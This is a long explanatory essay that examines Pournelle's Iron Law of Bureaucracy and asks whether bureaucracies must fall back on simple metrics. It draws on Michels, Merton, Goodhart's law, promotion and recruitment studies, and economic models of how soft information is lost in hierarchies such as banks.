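# Pournelle's Iron Law of Bureaucracy and why bureaucracies struggle to use nuanced metrics

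## What Pournelle's Iron Law says, and what it leaves out

Pournelle's Iron Law of Bureaucracy is the claim that people devoted to an organisation for its own sake always gain control of it, at the expense of people devoted to the work it exists to do. The American writer Jerry Pournelle (1933–2017) coined the law, which circulates mostly as a quotation on websites. A bureaucracy here means any public or private organisation that works through hierarchy, written rules and fixed roles, such as a ministry or a car maker's head office.

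People often attach to the law a second claim, that organisations run by people devoted to the organisation itself cannot use performance measures that take expertise to interpret, so they fall back on simple ones and lose sight of their original purpose. This may well be true of many organisations, but it does not follow from the law alone. The argument needs several more steps, each of which could fail.

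### Pournelle and his wordings

Pournelle's favourite examples of the law, NASA and the schools, come from places where he had worked or taken sides. Most readers knew him as a science fiction novelist or as a computer columnist for the magazine *Byte*, but before that he had a career in aerospace. He took a master's degree in psychology and a doctorate in political science, ran a laboratory at Boeing that studied how much heat astronauts could stand, and edited a large study of missile technology meant for the US Air Force. At North American Rockwell he was associate director of operations research (the use of mathematics to plan complicated operations) and took part in the Apollo programme. In 1970 he advised a Los Angeles group that opposed unionising schoolteachers.

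Pournelle coined many "laws". One was that every computer user needs at least one processor, and another was that when a computer fails, the trouble is usually a cable. The Iron Law is also a generalisation from experience, and he repeatedly pointed to apparent examples of it in his online journal, Chaos Manor.

In an early version of the law, Pournelle wrote that the people who serve the bureaucracy itself "always get in control", while those who serve its goals "have less and less influence, and sometimes are eliminated entirely". By April 2006 he had shifted the emphasis. In that month's version, which SurvivalBlog's *Editors’ Quote of the Day* reproduces, he no longer described anyone losing influence or being eliminated. He divided people into those who further the organisation's actual goals and those who work for the organisation itself, and wrote that the second kind always gains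 control and always writes the rules. His example was education, where he contrasted teachers who make sacrifices to teach children with union representatives who protect even the most incompetent teacher.

In a longer version, which was on his website by January 2012, Pournelle adds promotions to the things the winners control and writes that they "gain and keep" that control. This version also has the most examples. He lists dedicated classroom teachers, many of NASA's engineers, launch technicians and scientists, and even some agricultural scientists and advisers in the Soviet collective farming administration as people devoted to the organisation's goals. He lists many school administrators, professors of education and union officials, and much of the staff at NASA headquarters, as people devoted to the organisation itself.

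Pournelle was a committed Cold Warrior, but he still accepted that some Soviet advisers honestly believed in collective farming, so his law does not depend on an organization's goals being good. The union example fits less well. A union representative works for the union, which exists to protect teachers, so he belongs with the devoted teachers if judged by the union's goals and with the administrators only if judged by the school's.

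### Three claims in one

Pournelle's Iron Law makes three claims. Every bureaucracy contains people devoted to its goals and people devoted to the organization itself. The second group always ends up in control. It then writes the rules and decides who gets promoted.

Pournelle's division of people into two kinds is plausible as a rough description but hard to apply strictly. He defines the kinds by what people are devoted to, which nobody can see, but illustrates them with jobs. His hedges ("many of", "some", "much of") suggest he knew that people's jobs don't always match their devotion. A headquarters accountant may have joined NASA because she loves rockets, and an engineer may care mainly about his department's budget. Most people presumably care about both the mission and the organization, in proportions that change with their finances.

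Because the second claim includes the word "always", one clear counterexample would disprove it. But the problem with the first claim makes a counterexample hard to establish in practice. A defender of the law can conclude that whoever is in charge must have been devoted to the organisation itself all along, simply because they are in charge. A fair test would have to classify people before anyone knew who would gain control, and Pournelle offered only examples.

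The third claim looks largely like a restatement, since controlling an organisation mostly means writing its rules and handing out promotions. But control over promotions also lets a group pick its own successors, so the group can stay in charge without having to win control again. This is probably why "keep" and promotions appear in the same version.

### How measurement comes in

None of these claims is about measurement, and Pournelle does not discuss what the people in charge can know about the work below them or how they judge it. A made-up case shows how much this leaves open.

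Suppose a city education office wants its schools to teach children well. It needs a metric, meaning a number or category it can use to judge performance or make a decision. The office can't observe good teaching directly in time to act on it, because much of its effect appears decades later. The metric therefore has to be a proxy, which is something the office measures in place of the goal.

It can either send an experienced teacher into each school for a few days to watch lessons, read the pupils' exercise books and write a judgement, or give every pupil the same test and average the scores. The teacher's judgement is a nuanced metric, meaning that only someone who understands the goal and the circumstances can read it correctly. "Satisfactory" might be high praise for a school where half the children arrived last year speaking another language, and a warning for a school in a rich suburb.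 The average score is a simple measure, meaning that it gives the same reading whoever applies it, whether that is the inspector, the mayor or a clerk who has never been in a classroom.

A simple metric isn't necessarily worse than a nuanced one. An inspector can be lazy, prejudiced, or an old friend of the head teacher, and a machine-marked test at least avoids the last problem. Either kind of metric can use numbers or words. An expert who reads the score of 62 alongside the school's intake and last year's results is using it as part of a nuanced metric, while an inspector's report reduced to pass or fail becomes a simple one.

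Getting from the Iron Law to "bureaucracies cannot apply nuanced metrics" now takes four steps:

1. People who care about the education office more than about teaching come to run it.
2. Those people cannot make sense of what the inspectors know.
3. They therefore choose the test scores.
4. Once jobs and budgets depend on the scores, the scores stop tracking good teaching.

Pournelle's law supplies the first step but not the second, because being devoted to the organization doesn't make someone ignorant of its work. The head of the office might be a former inspector who is superb at reading reports but whose only ambition now is a bigger office. And a head who is devoted to children's education but oversees four hundred schools has no more time to read four hundred reports closely than a careerist has. If knowledge is lost on its way up, size and hierarchy seem more likely causes than motive.

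The reverse of the third step can also happen. Someone whose main aim is to protect the education office might hate test scores, because any newspaper can print a bad one, and prefer vague expert reports that need an insider to interpret them. The third step holds only if something makes simple measures the safer choice for those in charge, such as distrust from outsiders or the fear of having to defend a judgement call.

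The fourth step is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. David Manheim's *Overpowered Metrics Eat Underspecified Goals* (2016), an essay on Ribbonfarm, a blog about organisations and ideas, gives Goodhart's own 1975 version, in which an observed statistical pattern is likely to "collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". An earlier Ribbonfarm essay, *Goodhart's Law and Why Measurement is Hard* (2016), gives the popular version: "When a measure becomes a metric, it ceases to be a good measure." In the school case, high scores and good teaching may go together reasonably well while nothing depends on the scores. If salaries depend on them, teachers have a reason to drill old test papers, which raises the scores but does little else.

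*The Importance of Goodhart's Law* describes the process in stages. Managers replace the real goal, G, with a target, G\*, that is simpler and more explicit and has so far correlated with G. A few well-meaning subordinates notice the gap between the two and suggest a better target. Most pursue G\*, and in time they try every means of reaching it. Those who pursue only G\* have an advantage over those who pursue both, and eventually the correlation breaks down.

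That competitive advantage complicates the usual story, because the causation could run the other way. If the education office promotes the head teachers with the best scores, it will tend to promote the ones who dropped everything else, and eventually they will run the office. In this case the simple measure comes first, and people rather like Pournelle's second kind rise because of it.

Manheim thinks Goodhart's sentence is too sweeping. The regularity breaks because the people being measured understand the metric and have goals of their own. When the metric is close to the goal, the damage can be small. For example, a company can pay commissions on sales figures adjusted for profitability. This works fairly well, although the salespeople may then promise customers features that the engineers have to build cheaply.

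Manheim's Ribbonfarm essay also casts doubt on whether simple measures need a bureaucracy to take hold. He argues that vague goals are enough, because whatever is easy to measure takes their place. In one of his examples, he used Twitter without much purpose and gradually found himself chasing followers, retweets and "engagement". When he posted links to his own work, adding a picture of an interesting passage raised engagement. He later found from the figures that people were clicking on the picture to read it and ignoring the link, so the pictures lost him readers. One man's Twitter account is weak evidence about ministries, but it does show that a number can replace a goal without any administrators involved.

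### Michels and Merton

Pournelle's law has an older namesake, the iron law of oligarchy, which holds that every organisation, however democratic its beginnings, ends up under the rule of a few. It comes from *Political Parties*, a 1911 study of Europe's socialist parties and trade unions by the German-born sociologist Robert Michels.

Michels argues mainly from practical necessity that "who says organization, says oligarchy." Ten thousand members cannot meet, debate and settle every dispute, so they need delegates. *Oligarchy*, a set of extracts from the book, describes how these delegates begin as servants of the membership; many early English unions chose theirs by rotation or by lot. As the work grows more complicated, drawing lots no longer produces people who can do it, and the delegates become salaried professionals. The members can no longer follow the business and make do with summary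 reports. Their control becomes "purely fictitious", and the leaders become almost impossible to remove.

Michels comes closest to Pournelle on what the leaders want. In Surf Wiki's summary of the book, the German Social Democratic Party's administrators favoured expanding the organisation, and the expansion overshadowed the party's political programme. Michels saw no reason to expect the bureaucracy's interests to match those of the masses who had formed the party.

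But Pournelle draws the dividing line elsewhere. Michels separates leaders from led, while Pournelle separates people by their loyalties. Michels's leaders may start as sincere socialists and be changed by office, whereas in Pournelle's account one sort of person displaces the other. They also differ over experts, which matters more for the argument about metrics. Pournelle's experts, the teachers and engineers, lose. Michels's leaders win partly because they know things the members don't. If that is right, the people at the top ought to be rather good at reading a nuanced metric, provided they know the subject it measures. But Michels reports that candidates for union secretary had to pass an examination in legal matters and letter-writing, which are skills for running a union. The equivalent skills for the chiefs of an education office, in budgets and employment law, would not help them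 read an inspector's report.

Michels had much more evidence for his law than Pournelle had for his "always," yet even Michels's law is disputed. The German party had deliberately tried to govern itself democratically, so it was a hard test of his thesis and would be strong support for it if it held there. He also knew party life from the inside. The encyclopedia entry *Michels, Robert* traces his descriptions of orators and party congresses largely to his own experience. But his law has a famous exception in the International Typographical Union, a printers' union that Seymour Martin Lipset and two colleagues studied in *Union Democracy* (1956). In 2005, the sociologist Darcy Leach reviewed almost a century of debate and found no consensus on whether, or under what conditions, Michels was right.

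In 1940 the American sociologist Robert Merton gave a different account, which doesn't involve a struggle for control. His essay, reprinted in *Sociological Theory*, starts from the German sociologist Max Weber's picture of bureaucracy, in which trained, salaried experts work under general rules so that nobody has to issue new instructions for each case. The drawback is that officials must constantly sort cases into categories, using criteria set by the rules, and treat each case according to its category.

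Officials learn to respect the rules because the rules serve a purpose. After enough years they can lose sight of the purpose and still respect the rules, so that, in Merton's phrase, "an instrumental value becomes a terminal value". This is goal displacement, in which following a rule or hitting a measure replaces the original goal. An inspector may at first fill in a form because it helps her notice children who are struggling, and ten years later visit schools in order to fill in the form. No careerist has pushed her aside, and she may think herself as devoted to children as ever. For Merton, the same official can belong to both of Pournelle's groups at different times in her career.

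Merton also comes closer than Pournelle to explaining how bureaucracies choose metrics. Officials can apply a rule uniformly only if they all read its categories the same way, and a category is already a metric. An education office that applies rules uniformly will therefore lean towards simple measures under any chief, even one Pournelle would have counted among the devoted teachers.

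## How people devoted to the organisation come to control it

Pournelle's statements of his law don't explain how people devoted to the organisation gain control of it. It could happen in at least three ways. Superiors promote people for visible work, and a well-run meeting is easier to see from headquarters than a well-taught lesson. People who love the work itself may turn down administrative posts or leave. Organisations whose leaders neglect the budget may close, leaving mostly those whose leaders looked after it.

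None of this requires anyone to plot. A modest advantage is enough, provided it recurs at every promotion.

### A small advantage, repeated

Suppose the city education office recruits equal numbers of people devoted to teaching children and people devoted to the office itself. At every level, it promotes 30% of the officials devoted to the office and 20% of those devoted to teaching. One level up, those devoted to the office therefore outnumber the others by 1.5 to 1 and make up 60% of officials. Each further promotion multiplies this ratio by 1.5, so after n promotions it is 1.5ⁿ to 1. After four promotions, the ratio is about 5 to 1, and those devoted to the office make up about 84% of officials.

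The table shows the organisation-devoted share when the advantage favours them, when there is none, and when it favours the goal-devoted instead.

| Promotions | 1.5 to 1 in their favour | Even odds | 1.5 to 1 against them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 60% | 50% | 40% |
| 2 | 69% | 50% | 31% |
| 3 | 77% | 50% | 23% |
| 4 | 84% | 50% | 16% |

If the odds of promotion are even, the mix of staff stays the same at every level. If they favour devoted teachers instead, those teachers come to fill the top of the office. Recruiting mostly idealists gives only limited protection against control by people devoted to the organisation. Even if such people make up only one recruit in five, four promotions at odds of 1.5 to 1 in their favour bring their share to about 56%.

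But the example falls short of Pournelle's claim that people devoted to the organisation always gain control. If each city picks its chief at random from the officials who have had four promotions, about one city in six will have a chief who is devoted to teaching. After ten promotions, it would still be about one in sixty. For "always" to hold, people devoted to the goal would need to have no chance of promotion at some level.

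### What promotion rewards

The figure of 1.5 is invented, but real employers give advantages of about this size, and larger, for results they can see. *Promotions and the Peter Principle* (Benson, Li and Shue, 2019) covers 38,843 sales workers at 131 American firms between 2005 and 2011, of whom 1,553 became managers. On average, a worker had a 0.23% chance of promotion each month. Workers who sold twice as much as otherwise similar colleagues were about a third more likely to be promoted, and being the top seller on a team added another 0.66 percentage points to the monthly chance.

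Favouring strong sellers for promotion gave the firms worse managers. Benson and colleagues judged each new manager by how much the manager's subordinates sold, after allowing for how well the same people did under other managers. When a manager's own earlier sales were twice as high, each subordinate's sales were about 6% lower. This comparison alone could mislead, because a weak seller who wins promotion anyway presumably has other strengths. So they also looked at people who became managers only because their firm happened to be promoting a lot of people that month. Among these, too, the stronger sellers made worse managers. They estimated that a promotion rule aimed purely at finding good managers would have raised managerial quality by 30%.

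This pattern is called the Peter principle, after a satirical 1969 book by Laurence Peter and Raymond Hull, who wrote that "every employee tends to rise to his level of incompetence". Promoting the best sellers may still make sense for the firms, since the hope of promotion makes everyone else sell harder. Sales are also hard to fake. A record of working with colleagues predicted good management better than sales did, but workers could easily inflate it by sharing credit for each other's deals.

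This evidence supports the claim that employers promote on what they can see, even when this gives them worse managers. It does not show that doing so favours people devoted to the organisation. These firms could see sales, which are close to what the firms exist for, so they promoted the people who were best at the actual work. Promoting on visible work favours people devoted to the organisation only where the real work is hard to observe and the administrative work is easy to observe. That is plausible for schools, but less so for a rocket launch, which everyone can watch.

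The Peter principle also suggests a kinder reading of some of Pournelle's examples. A former star teacher who runs a school district badly may look to her teachers just like someone who only ever cared about the district office.

Employers can change what promotion rewards. In *Promotions and Productivity*, Deserranno, Kastrau and León-Ciliotta (2025) worked with Sierra Leone's health ministry to vary how much promotion from health worker to supervisor depended on merit. Ten months later, meritocratic promotion had raised health workers' productivity by 22%. This is evidence about the effort of people hoping for promotion, not the motives of those who got it. Still, if a ministry can change the rule, the odds in the table depend partly on policy.

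### Who applies

Selection begins with recruitment, before anyone is promoted. In 2010 Zambia's government was creating a civil service post for health workers in remote villages, and officials worried that the prospect of a career would attract people who cared less about the villagers. *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?* (Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues, 2020) tested this by randomly assigning each of 48 districts one of two recruitment posters. One invited people to "gain skills and boost your career", and the other asked, "Want to serve your community?" All the recruits later received the same information about careers and trained together for a year, so differences in their work should reflect who applied and whom the panels chose, rather than what the job offered them.

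The posters drew 2,457 applications, and 1,585 applicants came to an interview and answered questions about their skills and their attachment to the community. Applicants in the career districts had better exam results. Their average score for concern for the community was slightly lower, but the gap was small enough to be due to chance, and there was no gap among the most able applicants. Ashraf and colleagues suggest this is because an able person who applies for a modest rural health job despite good prospects elsewhere probably cares a good deal about the community.

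The interview panels usually chose the most capable candidates, so the health workers in the career districts were more capable than those in the other districts and cared just as much. They made 29% more household visits, and the share of young children who were underweight was 25% lower where they worked.

In Zambia, ambition and concern for the villagers appeared in the same people. This is awkward for Pournelle's law if ambition is treated as a sign of devotion to the organisation. But the result depended on the panels. If they had chosen people at random, the career districts might well have hired less public-spirited people.

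### Who stays

Committed people may also leave, and whether they do depends partly on how much say they have over their work. Gailmard and Patty (2007) show this in *Slackers and Zealots* with a mathematical model in which a legislature employs an official for up to two periods. The official is either a zealot, who cares about policy, or a slacker, who cares only about material rewards.

In each period the official picks a policy, x, and the outcome is y = x + ω, where ω is everything outside the official's control. The legislature wants y to be as close as possible to 0, while a zealot wants it close to some other number, p. Pay in the model does not depend on expertise, but the legislature can choose how much discretion, or authority to use their own judgement, to give the official. It sets a limit, D, and the official may pick any x between −D and D.

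An official who makes the effort to become an expert learns ω before choosing x. Suppose ω is always either 10 or −10, and a zealot's p is 3. If the legislature allows no discretion, x stays at 0 and the outcome misses the legislature's target of 0 by 10. An expert zealot with unlimited discretion can cancel out ω and produce an outcome of 3 every time, which the legislature much prefers to missing by 10. The legislature gains nothing by giving discretion to a non-expert zealot, who can push policy towards p but doesn't know ω and so can't correct for it. The legislature therefore gives more discretion to experts.

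Gailmard and Patty then assume that other employers pay better than the government. Slackers leave after the first period because they don't value discretion. Zealots who have become experts stay if they value the chance to shape policy more than the lost pay. Job security encourages people to become experts, because knowledge of one agency's affairs is worth little elsewhere and few would acquire it if they might soon lose their jobs. Committed experts end up in the agency's long-serving posts, which is roughly the opposite of what Pournelle described.

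This outcome fails if jobs are too insecure, if the pay gap is too wide, if expertise takes too much effort to acquire, or if the zealots want something too far from what the legislature wants. It also fails if nearly everyone is a zealot, because each of them can then take a better-paid job and trust a like-minded successor to do the work. In all these cases the legislature grants no discretion, nobody becomes an expert, and everyone leaves after one period. But if the government pays better than other employers, the slackers stay too.

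Promotion can also help an agency keep staff who are committed to its mission. Cameron, de Figueiredo and Lewis (2016) model an agency that cannot tie pay to performance, and find that the right wages and promotion standards can still sort slackers from zealots and encourage motivated staff to seek promotion. In the education office, staff committed to the mission would then be more likely to be promoted, contrary to Pournelle's law.

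These models may count only partly against Pournelle, because a slacker is not really devoted to the organisation. Slackers leave because nothing holds them, whereas someone who loves the office, with its ranks and routines, has as much reason to stay as any zealot. The zealots are also devoted to their own idea of good policy, which differs from the legislature's. An inspector who stays for thirty years to promote her favourite way of teaching reading may not be serving the office's goal.

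American federal records offer a partial check on whether people leave when they disagree with their leaders. *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations* (Spenkuch, Teso and Xu, 2023) linked the personnel records of almost two million federal employees between 1997 and 2019 to voter registrations. About 80% of political appointees were Democrats under Clinton and Obama, compared with about 30% under Bush and Trump. The party mix among career civil servants hardly changed, and sharing the president's party made no meaningful difference to their pay. The most senior career officials were a partial exception, as more of them left in the last quarter of the Obama administration.

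Serving under a president of the other party affected officials' work much more than their careers. Spenkuch and colleagues examined about 1.08 million contracts handled by 15,187 procurement officers, who buy goods and services for the government. They compared each officer's contracts under a president of the officer's own party with those under a president of the other party. Working under the other party raised cost overruns by about 1% of a contract's initial value, or about 6% of the average overrun. The effect came mostly from contracts of $25,000 or more, where an officer's effort probably matters more. In a separate survey, federal employees reported more effort, and identified more with their organisation's mission, when their party held the White House.

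Party affiliation is a poor measure of officials' devotion to an agency's goals. An environmental scientist who dislikes a president who wants to cut environmental rules may be the person most devoted to the agency's mission. Even so, if conflicts over purpose regularly drove officials out or blocked their careers, there should be more sign of it in these records. Unhappy officials seem more likely to stay and try less hard.

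### Which organisations survive

Selection can also work on whole organisations, even if nobody within them is promoted. Imagine 100 charities, half with leaders who put fundraising first and half with leaders who put the cause first. Each decade, 10% of the fundraising-first charities and 30% of the cause-first ones close. After forty years, about 33 fundraising-first charities and 12 cause-first charities remain, so the fundraising-first share has risen from 50% to 73%.

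This assumes that nobody founds new charities. People usually found a charity because they care about its cause, so each new one would bring the fundraisers' share back down. A city is also unlikely to close its education office because the chief is bad at budgets, so the process is probably weaker in government.

A more basic difficulty is that people can work to ensure an organisation survives without valuing it above its goal. A bankrupt charity can't help anyone, so even a leader who cares only about the cause has a strong reason to learn fundraising. From outside, it would be hard to tell this leader from one who simply likes running a charity.

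### What the people at the top want

"Devoted to the organisation" can cover several motives. The American economist Anthony Downs separated some of them in *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967) by describing five types of official. Climbers want more power, income and prestige, while conservers want to keep what they have. The other three have some loyalty beyond themselves: zealots to a particular policy, advocates to a broader set of functions or to their organisation, and statesmen to society as a whole.

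Pournelle's two groups don't correspond neatly to these five. Climbers and conservers are devoted to themselves, and a climber would leave the education office for a better job elsewhere. Only advocates are loyal to the organisation, and they usually believe in what it does. Downs also expected most officials to become conservers eventually, as they get older and their chances of promotion shrink.

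William Niskanen, another American economist, argued in a 1968 article and a 1971 book that the heads of government bureaus all try to get the largest possible budget, because their power, salary and prestige grow with it. They can often succeed, because officials in the bureau know what its services cost and the politicians who pay for them do not.

Suppose the city values the first school inspection of the year at £100 and each further one at £1 less than the one before, and every inspection costs £60. The city does best with about 40 inspections, because any more would cost more than they were worth. Those extra inspections would reduce the net benefit until, at about 80, the whole programme was worth £4,800 and cost £4,800, leaving the city no better or worse off than with no inspections. Niskanen's bureau chief asks for 80, so the inspection service is twice the size it should be.

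On this theory nobody has to push the devoted teachers aside, because anyone who becomes chief will act this way. The main objection is the bureau-shaping model of the British political scientist Patrick Dunleavy. He pointed out that much of a department's budget may pass through to contractors or other public bodies, which does little for the senior officials who would have to fight for it. He thought they would rather do interesting policy work in a small office close to power, and would gladly hand the routine work to someone else. Niskanen's chief would hire more inspectors, while Dunleavy's might contract inspection out. Pournelle would presumably count both as devoted to the organisation, so his law can't predict whether the people who win control will expand their staff or contract the work out.

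### "Always", and the two kinds of people

The law's claim that such people "always" gain control is too strong. Even the most favourable version of the promotion argument supports only a strong tendency with plenty of exceptions, and Gailmard and Patty describe conditions under which the tendency reverses. A defender of the law could reasonably say that permanent staff still control American government departments, even though presidents appoint outsiders to head them. Pournelle counted control over promotions as part of control, and those outsiders seem to have little effect on career officials' pay and advancement.

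The law is believable in a weaker form, in which people devoted to the organisation tend to rise where superiors can't easily see the real work and where staff committed to its goals have too little discretion to make staying worthwhile. Schools may well fit this description, which could be why Pournelle found them such a good example.

His division of people into two kinds fits the evidence less well. In the study by Spenkuch and colleagues, the same procurement officers performed better or worse depending on who was president. Korean public employees also tend to lose public service motivation in their first years of work, according to earlier research cited in *Managerial Functions and Public Service Motivation Among Early-Career Public Servants* (2026). This decline fits Merton's account, in which officials gradually forget what the rules are for, better than it fits a contest between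 two fixed groups.

The selection argument also works if people differ by degree rather than falling into two kinds. Suppose devotion to the organisation follows a bell curve, as height does, and each standard deviation (a measure of spread) of extra devotion multiplies a person's chance of promotion by 1.5. Each round of promotion then raises the average devotion of those promoted by about 0.4 standard deviations. After four promotions, the average official is more devoted than about 95% of recruits were.

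But this doesn't show how devoted the same officials are to the goals. If the two loyalties are unrelated, four rounds of promotion will leave devotion to the goals unchanged, and the people at the top will differ from the recruits only in caring more about the organisation. Promotion will reduce devotion to the goals only if people who care more about the organisation tend to care less about its purpose, which Pournelle took for granted.

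Ashraf and colleagues collected some of the data a fair test of the law would need when they measured Zambian applicants' ambition and concern for the community before the panels hired anyone. But by 2019, only five of the 307 health workers who took the job had applied to train for a higher post, too few to show whether the more ambitious or the more community-minded workers tend to rise.

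## Why expert judgement is lost on its way up a hierarchy

Even if people devoted to the organisation come to run it, they may still be able to use what its experts know. The Iron Law leads to simple measures only if something stops the inspectors' knowledge from reaching the chief of the city education office, or leaves it with little meaning by the time it arrives.

This can happen even with a good chief and an honest inspector. The inspector may not bother to find out things she can't pass on. Her goals may differ slightly from the chief's, so the chief can't take her finer distinctions at face value. The chief may also not know her well enough to tell what she means by "satisfactory". Much of the best evidence comes from banks, where loan officers do similar work and leave better records.

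### Hard and soft information

Economists who study banks distinguish between hard and soft information. *Information* (Liberti and Petersen, 2019) describes hard information as quantitative, easy to store and easy to pass on impersonally, with content that doesn't depend on how it was collected. For example, the income on a tax return means the same to the clerk who copied it as to the director who reads it in another city.

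Soft information is information whose meaning depends on the context and on the person who collected it. Stein (2002), in *Information Production and Capital Allocation*, defines it more strictly as information that only the person who produced it can verify. His example is a loan officer who has worked with the president of a small company and come to believe that the president is honest, prudent and hardworking. The officer can write this in a report, but his superiors cannot check it. Stein took the idea from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who wrote in 1945 about knowledge that "by nature cannot enter into statistics".

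Hard information can still take expertise to understand. Stein gives the example of geological studies for an oil well, which a manager can hand over intact but which are useful only to a chief executive who knows some geology. A nuanced metric can therefore pass through many levels of a hierarchy if it rests on documents that someone at the top understands, but the inspector's impression of a lesson is more likely to be lost.

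### Why experts stop looking

Stein argues that when a distant superior makes the decisions, staff have less reason to gather soft information in the first place. He imagines a loan officer in Little Rock, Arkansas, deciding whether to put effort into learning about local businesses.

Suppose the officer runs his own small bank, with $2 million to lend and two applicants, each equally likely to be good or bad. On figures that Stein considers reasonable, a good applicant earns the bank $100,000 on a $1 million loan and $190,000 on a $2 million loan, while a bad one earns it $50,000 on a $1 million loan. Without research, the officer splits the money equally. If one applicant is good and the other bad, research lets him lend everything to the good one and earn $190,000 instead of $150,000. This happens half the time, and in the other cases splitting is already the best choice, so research is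 worth $20,000 on average.

Now suppose the Little Rock officer works for a large bank that also has a branch in Tulsa. Headquarters can't judge individual applicants, but it can recognise a branch where both applicants are good. A quarter of the time, both of Tulsa's applicants are good, and headquarters sends Little Rock's money to Tulsa unless both of Little Rock's applicants are good too. When the money goes to Tulsa, whatever the officer has learned about his own applicants is useless. His research is now worth $15,000 on average, so he does less of it.

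Headquarters had a good reason to move the money, and the bank as a whole may gain from being able to do so. In Stein's model, either arrangement can perform better, depending on how much the risk of losing their funds affects the officers' effort.

If the officer can prove what he knows, the hierarchy has the opposite effect. Stein's loan officers like having more money to lend, much as Niskanen's bureau chiefs like bigger budgets. An officer with documents showing that both his applicants are good can win money from Tulsa, and on Stein's figures this prospect can be worth about ten times as much to him as choosing better between his own applicants. So he will put his effort into things he can document, even where documents are a poor way to learn about a borrower. Stein expects such an organisation to produce many thorough reports that are "ultimately not terribly informative". He also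 mentions a university department head who collects letters from outside scholars after deciding to offer someone tenure. The head may learn nothing from the letters, but they help him persuade a dean who knows less about the subject.

This looks a lot like what people complain about in bureaucracies, yet nobody in the model cares more about procedure than about good loans. The officers want bigger branches, but they try to make good loans with whatever money they are given.

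Organisations with the same chart can also behave differently. Stein shows that a chief executive does less research of her own when her officers are well informed, and that they do less when she is likely to overrule them. The same bank could therefore settle into a "control-freak" pattern, where the chief is busy and the officers are discouraged, or a "laissez-faire" one, where the officers are well informed and the chief mostly leaves them alone. Two education offices of the same size could differ in the same way. Stein also finds that cutting out middle managers can encourage the people above and below them to do more research, so extra layers do more harm where the information is soft.

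### How a fine judgement becomes a coarse grade

Even if the inspector has done her research anyway and knows exactly what a school needs, she may be unable to tell the chief. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed why, using a mathematical model of advice between people who want slightly different things.

In a simple version, a school's need for extra money, ω, is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The inspector knows ω and the chief doesn't. The chief chooses a grant, a, and wants it to match the need, so his loss is (a − ω)². The inspector has grown fond of the schools she visits and wants each grant to be a little higher than the need, so her loss is (a − ω − b)². Both of them know her bias, b, but the chief can't check what she tells him about the school.

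Suppose the scale runs from 0 to 100 and the bias is 5 points. If the chief believed exact figures, the inspector would report 45 for a school that needs 40. A chief who expected this would subtract 5, so the inspector would report 50. Each would keep adjusting to the other, and exact figures would soon be meaningless.

Broad grades can work where exact figures fail, because an inspector who exaggerates must then jump a whole grade, which may bring far more money than even she wants. The chief's best response to a grade is a grant in the middle of the range it covers. For inspectors to report grades truthfully, one whose school lies exactly on the boundary between two grades must find the two grants equally good, so her ideal grant, the boundary plus b, must lie halfway between them. It follows that each range is longer than the one below it by 4b. *Feedback Design in the Shadow of Strategic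 Communication* (2026) works through the algebra for a closely related case.

Since the ranges have to add up to 1, the lowest of N ranges has length (1 − 2N(N − 1)b)/N, a formula that appears in *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026). This length must be more than zero. The largest usable number of grades is therefore the largest N for which 2N(N − 1)b is below 1. With b = 0.05, three grades give 0.6 and four give 1.2, so the inspector and the chief can use three:

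| Inspector's grade | School's true need | Length of range | Chief's grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 to 13.3 | 13.3 | 6.7 |
| Medium | 13.3 to 46.7 | 33.3 | 30 |
| High | 46.7 to 100 | 53.3 | 73.3 |

The inspector would like the school that needs 40 to get 45. If she reports "medium", the chief gives it 30, which is 15 less than she wants. If she reports "high", he gives it 73.3, which is about 28 more than she wants. So she reports "medium". She would also report "medium" for a school that needs 20, so the chief gives both schools 30. Both reports are true, but they leave out the difference between the schools, which she knew.

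The number of possible grades falls quickly as the bias grows. With a bias of 1 point (b = 0.01) there can be seven grades, and with 25 points (b = 0.25) only one, so the chief learns nothing and gives every school 50. At most three grades are possible for any bias from about 4.2 to just under 8.3 points, according to the thresholds in *Linguistic Indirectness in Public Cheap-Talk Games* (2025). The paper also extends the model to conversations with witnesses, who can increase the effective bias and so reduce the number of possible grades. This may happen when an inspector writes a report that the school's head teacher will also read.

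These numbers are also the best case. The inspector may instead say nothing useful while the chief ignores her, and this outcome is always possible because neither can gain by changing only their own behaviour.

In the example, a disagreement of 5 points makes the chief's grants miss the true need by about 10 points on average. If he let the inspector set the grants, they would always be exactly 5 points too high, which is better for him. Asking for a report and keeping the decision can therefore be worse than delegating it, at least when the bias is small.

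The model leaves out much that would help in a real office. Its inspector sends one message about one school, but a real one might work for the same chief for twenty years and suffer if he caught her exaggerating. Coarse reports may even have a benefit. *Hierarchical reporting aggregation and information cascades* (2006) presents a model in which superiors who receive only a recommendation rely more on their own views, while those who receive all the details tend to rubber-stamp the recommendation.

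### What happened in banks

If Stein is right, big banks should avoid borrowers whom a lender can judge only by getting to know them. *Does Function Follow Organizational Form?* (Berger, Miller and colleagues, 2002) tested this on 1,131 American firms with fewer than 500 employees, using a 1993 survey of small-business finance. About 43% of the firms had no formal financial records. Among firms of similar size, those with records borrowed from banks about 24% larger than the banks that lent to firms without them.

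A plain comparison of large and small banks could mislead, because firms partly choose their bank, and a firm with messy accounts may look for a small one. Berger and colleagues therefore concentrated on differences in bank size that the firms hadn't chosen. They predicted the size of each firm's bank from the typical size of banks in its area and from how freely its state had let banks open branches. They then compared a bank a quarter of the way up the size range with one three-quarters of the way up:

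| Predicted outcome for the borrowing firm | Bank with $163 million in assets | Bank with $7.69 billion in assets |
|---|---|---|
| Deals with the bank mainly by phone or post | 15% | 38% |
| Length of the relationship | 8.8 years | 4.5 years |
| Has no other lender | 74% | 27% |
| Share of trade credit paid late | 26% | 43% |

The distance between firm and bank also more than doubled. Trade credit is money a firm owes its suppliers, and paying it late is a very expensive way to borrow, so late payment suggests that the bank won't lend enough. The late-payment result comes from only 546 firms. Both it and the result for phone and post became too uncertain to rely on when Berger and colleagues used the state branching rules alone to predict bank size. The results for distance, length and exclusivity held up.

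The size of the bank mattered, but the size of the holding company that owned it generally did not. Berger and colleagues suggest this is because the individual banks still made the lending decisions. If so, an organisation can grow very large without losing its soft information, provided the people at the top actually leave decisions to the people below them.

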